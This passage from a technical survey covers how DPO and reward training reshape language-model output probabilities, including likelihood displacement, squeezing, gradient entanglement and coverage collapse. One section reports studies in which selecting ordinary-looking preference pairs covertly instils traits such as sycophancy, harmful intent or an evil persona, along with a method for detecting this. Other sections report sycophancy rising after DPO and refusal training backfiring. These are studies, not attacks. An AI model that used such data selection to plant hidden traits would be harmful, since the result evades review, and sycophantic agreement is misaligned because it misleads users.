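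Young concludes that standard training cannot produce safe behaviour deep into a response, however long it runs, and proposes an extra term that rewards a return to safe behaviour at every position. The proof assumes a fixed score that depends only on the output, and covers one prompt and one turn at a time. A real reward model makes errors, which can create a signal at late positions. The main result about where the policy ends up also assumes that each position has its own parameters. In an appendix, Young allows for shared weights and finds that late positions can then change too, but only as a side effect uncorrelated with the score.

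Two further limits apply to preference training in general. Some properties of an output aren't settled until it ends, since a summary can be accurate for nine sentences and wrong in the tenth. DPO on a fixed dataset also pushes the probability of every token in both outputs up or down, and these pushes may not cancel at late positions if another model wrote the outputs.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the later parts of responses contribute to training in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length and trained on what was left. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. The last row shows how often GPT-4o preferred a DPO-trained model's answers to those of a standard baseline model, adjusted for length.

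| | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork data | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback data | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| Reward model, RLHFlow data | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| DPO model, Skywork data | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

The model's win rate before DPO was 21.5%, so training on the first quarter of each response did not improve it, while training on the first 40% improved it as much as training on the full response. Some losses don't show in the overall scores. With the Skywork data truncated to 40%, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning rose from 70% to 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 81% to 70%. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve test results while moving a model further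 from what people want.

The per-token KL divergence between a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its reference model was highest over the first tokens and then dropped sharply. In another test, the DPO model wrote the beginning of each response and the reference model finished it. This gave higher reward for the same total divergence than blending the two models' probabilities throughout.

The end of a response can change even when the two models diverge little there. Both models' probabilities at a late position depend on the text so far, which the DPO model generated. If that text opens with a careful explanation, the reference model is also likely to continue carefully, so a change to a few early tokens can alter everything that follows.

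### Traits that no single pair shows

Because each update affects so many other outputs, a large dataset can teach something that a person reading it would not find. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed how to bring this about by selecting from ordinary preference pairs. They write an instruction that describes a trait, such as always responding in Spanish, and measure how much it changes a model's preference within each pair:

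score = (log P of preferred − log P of rejected, with the instruction) − (the same difference without it)

Suppose the two log probabilities are −100 and −104 without the instruction and −101 and −107 with it. The difference grows from 4 to 6, so the pair scores 2. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train another model on them without the instruction.

Models trained this way responded in a language absent from the data, favoured a particular animal or took on the persona of an evil ruler. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the team first removed pairs directly related to the trait. The effects also appeared in models from different families than the scoring model.

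The proposed explanation is that many weak pushes add up. Suppose each selected pair moves the model 0.05 units towards the trait and about 1 unit at random in either direction. Over 25,000 pairs, the movement towards the trait adds up to 1,250 units, while the random movement adds up to only about 158 because it largely cancels out.

This rests on the assumption that a response's log probability is approximately the inner product of two vectors, one for the instruction and one for the prompt and response together. If it holds, fine-tuning acts much like adding an instruction. Syla and Li offer the working hypothesis that the prompt-and-response vectors are similar across models, which would explain the transfer between model families.

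In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the selection with a 1-billion-parameter model, using it to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit either sycophancy or a wish to harm people. DPO on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with DPO on random pairs.

They also developed a way to detect such effects by searching for a written instruction that lowers the DPO loss on the dataset while the model's weights stay fixed. For almost every model, at least one of three searches found an instruction that revealed the trait, while random pairs nearly always yielded generic instructions. Some results were odd, such as an instruction recovered from the sycophancy data that contained a promise to give only compliments, then a warning that the writer was "very judgmental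 about carbs".

In these experiments, someone with a trait in mind chose about 3% of a dataset. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar but unintended effect in the data behind a published model, Olmo 3 7B. They asked multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged the answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

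About half of the DPO data paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the larger model's response was always preferred. The larger model gave in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the preferences produced one that gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 further training runs with different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates strongly predicted the trained model's rate.

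The pairs contain almost nothing that looks like sycophancy. Only 4% of the dataset is multi-turn conversations. A user corrects a fact in just 11 examples, and none of the replies is sycophantic. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair accepted a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. The covariance between agreement and reward therefore can't explain the increase, at least for agreement visible in the training responses.

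Blank and colleagues could not trace the effect to a small group of pairs either. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method ranked as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Selecting 25,000 pairs with Aden-Ali and colleagues' score raised sycophancy by less than three percentage points more than a random selection did, although the same score worked on the older dataset that Hu and colleagues used. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect.

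Six other methods that learn from good and bad examples, including IPO and SimPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Imitating the preferred responses raised it less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the models learned the trait mainly from the contrast between the two sources. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic and also differ from small ones in many other ways, so the experiments don't fully separate transferring sycophancy from learning to resemble a more capable model. The increase was smaller when the responses came from a varied pool of models and a judge chose between them.

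### What remains of the rejected behaviour

Softmax never returns exactly zero, so preference training can only make rejected kinds of output rarer. This also makes them harder to find by testing. If a rejected behaviour has a 1 in 10,000 chance per response, it should appear about 100 times in a million responses, but a test of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

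These figures are averages over the prompts people send, and the probability can be much higher for some prompts than for others. Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023, within a theoretical framework, that if a behaviour still has any probability, some prompt will make it likely.

Output probabilities alone cannot show whether a model has lost the ability to produce something or just produces it less often. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a small model, GPT-2 medium, before and after DPO trained it to avoid toxic language. Each layer contains 4,096 stored vectors. When the text so far activates one of them, the layer adds it to the model's internal state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

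Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then looked for the stored vectors most similar to the direction it had learned. Several of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the internal state lowered the average toxicity score of the model's responses to 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the vector contributed to the toxic output.

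Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations, until it stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights had barely changed, and the toxic vectors were almost unchanged. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less often. The researchers describe the ability to produce toxic text as bypassed rather than removed, and they brought the toxic behaviour back.

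This result comes from one small model, one trait and a short training run that hardly changed the weights. Training that changes them much more could alter the vectors themselves, but the DPO loss does not particularly favor that. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two outputs, so it is equally low whether the model has lost an ability or bypassed it.

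## From 2024: when training makes the preferred output less likely

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred output from −100 to −105 and that of the rejected output from −100 to −115. The margin rises from 0 to 10, so the loss falls, but the model is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred output. Wills and colleagues point out that their guarantee for DPO allows this.

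In 2024 Pal, Tajwar, Pang and others reported that the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs often both fall during training. Other outputs must gain the probability that these two lose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

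### One prompt and one token

Researchers had attributed the effect to models that were too small, to interference between many training examples or tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested for it after removing almost all of these possible causes. Each prompt was a statement, and the model answered with a single token indicating whether it agreed. They trained three models to imitate the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

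| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
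| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest of these falls, in Llama-3-8B, did no harm, because the model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and the same words after a space, so probability could move to another form of the same word. The dangerous falls occurred when the two compared tokens meant nearly the same thing. Similar results appeared without the imitation stage, and with IPO in place of DPO, so displacement does not require any of the causes proposed earlier.

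### How preferring No to Never can produce Yes

A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of that token's output vector and the hidden state, the feature vector for the text so far. Changing the hidden state therefore changes every logit.

DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the preferred token, No, has the vector (−2, 0) and the rejected token, Never, has (−3, 1). The difference is (1, −1), and with beta and the step size both at 1, the first step moves the hidden state by half that difference.

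| | Output vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 0) | 0.60 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 1) | 0.30 | −2 | 0.08 |
| Yes (not compared) | (2, 0) | 0.10 | +1 | 0.51 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 2:1 to 5.4:1, but the model now usually answers "Yes". In this example, the first coordinate runs from negative to affirmative. "Never" is more negative than "No", so the direction that favours "No" over "Never" also points towards "Yes".

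Whether No becomes more or less likely also depends on the size of the move. A very small move raises No's probability slightly, to about 0.604, because Never loses more than Yes gains. Once the move exceeds about 0.13 × (1, −1), No's probability is lower than it was at the start.

Razin and colleagues prove a general rule for training in very small steps. The preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, when its output vector has a large inner product with the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens have vectors that point in the direction of the preferred vector minus the rejected one. Among tokens that are neither preferred nor rejected, those whose vectors point most strongly in that direction gain the most.

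DPO also adjusts the output vectors. That part of the update raises No's logit, lowers Never's and leaves the others unchanged, as in the proof for independent logits, so it always makes the preferred token more likely. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for one-token outputs when the hidden state is frozen. Displacement of a single token therefore depends on how much of the update passes through the hidden state, which all the tokens share.

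### A similarity score for whole outputs

An output of many tokens has a hidden state at every position. Razin and colleagues add up these states for each output, giving H(w) for the preferred output and H(l) for the rejected one, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

where the dot stands for an inner product. If H(w) is (4, 1) and H(l) is (6, 1), the score is 25 − 17 = 8. If H(l) is (1, 4) instead, the score is 8 − 17 = −9. A higher score predicts more displacement. The exact theorem gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers found that most coefficients were positive and set them all to 1.

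To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its preferred outputs fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement in this test.

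In high-scoring pairs, the rejected output was often longer than the preferred one. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected output adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore also use a version of the score that corrects for length.

### Training a model to refuse

Their most worrying result came from a realistic task, teaching chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and another model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred one. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. DPO then trained each model on its pairs.

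The share of requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. These figures are for training requests, and refusal rates on new requests dropped by similar amounts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety doesn't explain the drop.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of them both responses were refusals. DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, much as it trained a model to prefer No to Never, and probability shifted to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

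### Pushing down an output that is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland asked where the lost probability goes. Their answer is the squeezing effect, which appears even when every output has its own logit. When training only lowers the log probability of a rejected output, that output's logit falls and the logits of the other outputs rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely of these gains the most.

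| | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely output | 0.700 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| Second output | 0.200 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| Third output | 0.090 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| Rejected output | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected output's probability could fall by at most one percentage point, but the most likely output gained ten points, nearly all of them from outputs that nobody had rejected. Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the rejected output always falls and that the probability of the most likely other output always rises. They describe the fall in the remaining outputs' probabilities as a trend, which is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when the rejected output is unlikely.

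A DPO step also pushes the preferred output up. When both outputs are single tokens with their own logits, the side effects of the two pushes on all other tokens cancel exactly. In longer outputs, they cancel only up to the first token that differs. After that token, the two pushes act on different contexts, so nothing cancels the side effects of the push against the rejected output.

In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, every kind of response they tracked became less likely during DPO. But the summed log probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred response rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This was faster than the log probability of the preferred responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability is one reason some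 models repeat phrases after DPO. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fall further.

### Two gradients in one update

The gradient of an output's log probability is the list of its slopes with respect to all the model's weights. Write g(w) for the preferred output's gradient and g(l) for the rejected output's. Yuan and colleagues show that a small DPO step changes the two log probabilities by approximately

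change in log P(w) = c × ( g(w) · g(w) − g(w) · g(l) )

change in log P(l) = c × ( g(w) · g(l) − g(l) · g(l) )

where c is a positive number. They call this gradient entanglement, because each output's change depends on the other's gradient. If g(w) is (2, 1) and g(l) is (3, 1), the three inner products are 5, 7 and 10. The preferred output's log probability then changes by −2c and the rejected output's by −3c, so both fall and the margin grows by c. With the two gradients swapped, the changes are +3c and +2c, so both rise.

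Both patterns occur in real training. On Reddit summaries, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs both fell in Llama-3 8B and both rose in Mistral 7B. The upward pattern is a separate problem for safety training, because the unsafe output becomes more likely even as the margin improves.

Yuan and colleagues trace much of the entanglement to words that the two outputs share after they first differ. Suppose the correct response is "Positive sentiment" and the incorrect one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.95 after "Positive" and 0.90 after "Negative". The upward push on the word's logit is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the downward push is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If the updates in each context carry over fully to the other, the net push is −0.05, even though "sentiment" is equally right in both responses.

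They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred one gained probability. When both responses ended in the same extra words, the preferred one lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The formula is only approximate, however. With shared endings, the preferred response became less likely even though the measured gradients did not meet the formula's condition for a decrease.

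### How the three accounts fit together

The CHES score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' expression for the preferred output, but with the sign reversed and summed hidden states in place of gradients. It therefore estimates entanglement with only one pass through the data and no gradients. The squeezing effect mainly concerns which outputs gain probability. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) links all three in one equation and attributes the squeezing effect to the same inner product of gradients.

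In OLMo-1B, "No" was by far the most likely token at first, with a probability of 0.85. If each token's logit could change independently, pushing "Never" down would have made "No" even more likely. Its fall to 0.01 therefore requires shared vectors as well as softmax. For long outputs, no theory yet predicts whether the outputs that gain probability will be good or bad, and Razin and colleagues leave this question open.

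### When displacement is harmless

If a preferred summary becomes a thousand times less likely while equally good rewordings become more likely, users won't notice. Razin and colleagues suspect that this is common in general instruction following, where DPO has often improved results.

Sometimes training should make the preferred output less likely. A judge would prefer the padded summary to the inaccurate one, but the best policy at beta 1 still lowers the padded summary's probability from 0.50 to 0.433, because the concise summary is better still. A developer who trains a model on pairs of its own mediocre answers should expect some displacement even if the training works perfectly.

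Yuan and colleagues point out that the case is different when the preferred outputs are correct proofs, working code or demonstrations by a stronger model. The developer wants the model to produce these outputs, or at least not to become less likely to produce them. Displacement is most dangerous when the acceptable answers form a narrow category, such as refusals, and harmful answers are close to them.

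### Filtering, imitation and fresh samples

For the refusal task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also raised the rate, but keeping more lowered it again. Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter mostly selected comparisons that a person would have considered informative. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement either.

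Another remedy is to add an imitation term to the loss, directly rewarding the model for making the preferred output more likely. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison on Reddit summaries, all four losses with such a term made the preferred outputs more likely, while plain DPO made them less likely. In the refusal experiment, an imitation term kept refusals from falling but raised them less than filtering did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats that comparison and still describes displacement as a critical problem for methods like DPO.

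Sampling the pairs from the model itself, which makes them on-policy data, should weaken the squeezing effect. Outputs written by people or other models are often very unlikely under the model being trained, but its own samples usually are not. Ren and Sutherland give this as the reason on-policy training often works better. On-policy training can still fail, as it did in the refusal experiment, which used the models' own outputs.

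Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, 2025) compared the two kinds of data by the quality of the resulting answers, but did not track displacement. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The same model judged both kinds of pairs.

| Starting model | Before DPO | After DPO on existing outputs | After DPO on its own outputs |
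|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, supervised only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on existing outputs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, which its own samples can't supply, and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Zephyr's results fit this well. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also warns that relying too much on a model's own samples can make training unstable.

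### Losses that restrain the downward push

If the downward push on the rejected output is what makes the preferred output less likely, a developer can weaken that push. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected output's part of the margin by a number f between 0 and 1. In the example with gradients (2, 1) and (3, 1), the preferred output's log probability then changes by c × (5 − 7f) and the rejected output's by c × (7 − 10f). So f must be below about 0.714 for the preferred output to become more likely, and above 0.70 for the rejected output to become less likely.

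Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band and adjust the two pushes during training to stay inside it. Some value always works, because the length of g(w) divided by the length of g(l), here 0.707, is never outside the band. Yuan and colleagues had already proposed using this ratio. But the margin grows more slowly, in the example only about an eighth as fast as under DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that a step of their method leaves the preferred output more likely than a DPO step does whenever the two gradients have a positive inner product, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback pairs they tested. The margin ends up smaller than under DPO if g(w) · g(l) is less than g(l) · g(l), which was true of 81.7% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues recommend an f close to 1, which reduces the margin only a little.

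A fixed f weakens every downward push, including useful ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) weakens the push only for rejected outputs that are already unlikely. Its multiplier depends on the geometric mean of the probabilities of the rejected output's tokens. At the default settings, the multiplier is 0.99 when this mean is 0.20, 0.50 when it is 0.10, and 0.02 when it is 0.02.

They compared several methods on the same small model (410 million parameters) and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. All figures are changes in log probability from the starting model. Cal-DPO is a version of DPO that also pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

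| Method | Margin | Preferred outputs | Unrelated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after imitating both outputs | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

A change of −11.90 makes an output about 150,000 times less likely, and +1.17 makes it about three times as likely. IPO and Gate-DPO reached the same margin while changing the outputs' probabilities quite differently, so we can't tell from the margin alone whether training has made the preferred outputs less likely. Gating also improved the preferred outputs' probability in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

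Higher probabilities for the preferred outputs don't necessarily mean better answers. For the method in the table's second row, Ren and Sutherland first trained the model to imitate both outputs, so that the rejected one was no longer unlikely when DPO began. Mouiche and Bahi found that this didn't raise the preferred outputs' probabilities. But in Ren and Sutherland's own test, after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model's answers better than the standard method's 69% of the time, and Claude did 60% of the time.

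Other recent proposals change different parts of the method. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the loss but changes the optimizer to avoid directions in which the downward push grows rapidly. It reports better results from DPO on three models.

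### Losing the best output while the reward rises

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of some outputs. GRPO does this to any answer that scores below its group's average, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the analysis of squeezing to this case. Wrong answers often contain steps that correct answers need, and Ren describes a method for finding tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise.

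Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute the limited range of problems that models solve after GRPO to squeezing. In their tests, more training did not steadily raise the share of competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve within 128 tries. To address this, they alternate GRPO with training the model to imitate its own earlier answers, favouring unlikely answers even when they are wrong. On one benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of problems within 128 tries, 10 percentage points more than with GRPO alone.

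In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (November 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that reward training can make the best output less likely even without shared weights or sampling errors. Suppose three outputs have separate logits, and the policy follows the exact REINFORCE update with a step size of 1.

| | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
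|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output | 1 | 0.0100 | +0.005 | 0.0095 |
| Good output | 0.9 | 0.590 | +0.212 | 0.687 |
| Bad output | 0 | 0.400 | −0.216 | 0.304 |
| Average reward | | 0.541 | | 0.628 |

The best output's logit rises at a rate proportional to its tiny probability, so the good output's logit rises faster. The best output's probability falls to about 0.0003 after roughly 9,000 steps, while the average reward is near 0.9. By then the bad output has almost vanished, and the best output's probability starts to recover, but it takes more than 30,000 steps in total to overtake the good output's.

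Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best output, so a higher number is worse. For any target shortfall ε ≤ 1/64 from the maximum reward, they construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples. REINFORCE raises the average reward at every step, yet at some point the number of samples the policy needs is exponential in 1/√ε. The number of training steps grows at least as fast as ε shrinks. Best-of-n sampling from the starting model would solve the same problem with a small, fixed number of samples.

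The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, beta must be about as small as ε. A penalty that weak starts to counteract the fall in the best output's probability only after that probability has become exponentially small.

The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that they are typical. Huang and colleagues expect the collapse to persist in realistic training because it requires so few conditions. The theorem does not show whether the collapse explains the losses that Huo and colleagues measured, since their models also had shared weights and noisy updates.

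### Resetting the reference model

The remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. With beta at 1, the optimum for the first round raises the probability of the best output in the example from 0.0100 to 0.0145. Each round multiplies the ratio of its probability to the good output's by exp(0.1), or about 1.105, so it becomes more likely than the good output after 41 rounds. A single round with beta at 1/41 would have the same optimum as those 41 rounds, but the strong penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting point, where gradient steps can reach it without first losing the best output.

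Real training only approximates each round's optimum, and the errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round comes close enough, the final shortfall is at most

beta × log(2 × starting coverage) / number of rounds

and for most prompts, no policy along the way produces a best output less than half as often as the starting model did. With 41 rounds, "most" means at least 77%. For a simplified PPO with resets and a network whose features stay fixed, the number of gradient steps grows roughly as 1/ε³ instead of exponentially. Clipping plays a different part in their analysis. It limits how much data each round needs but does not prevent collapse by itself.

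Developers had arrived at resets by experiment. *DeepSeekMath* reset its reference model between rounds, and the methods used to train Kimi K1.5 and K2 do the same within their loss. *ProRL*, which describes a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, reported that a penalty against a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow progress.

The guarantee concerns reaching the outputs with the highest reward, so its value depends on how accurately the reward measures output quality. Resets also remove the lasting pull towards the original model, so they are easier to justify when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.
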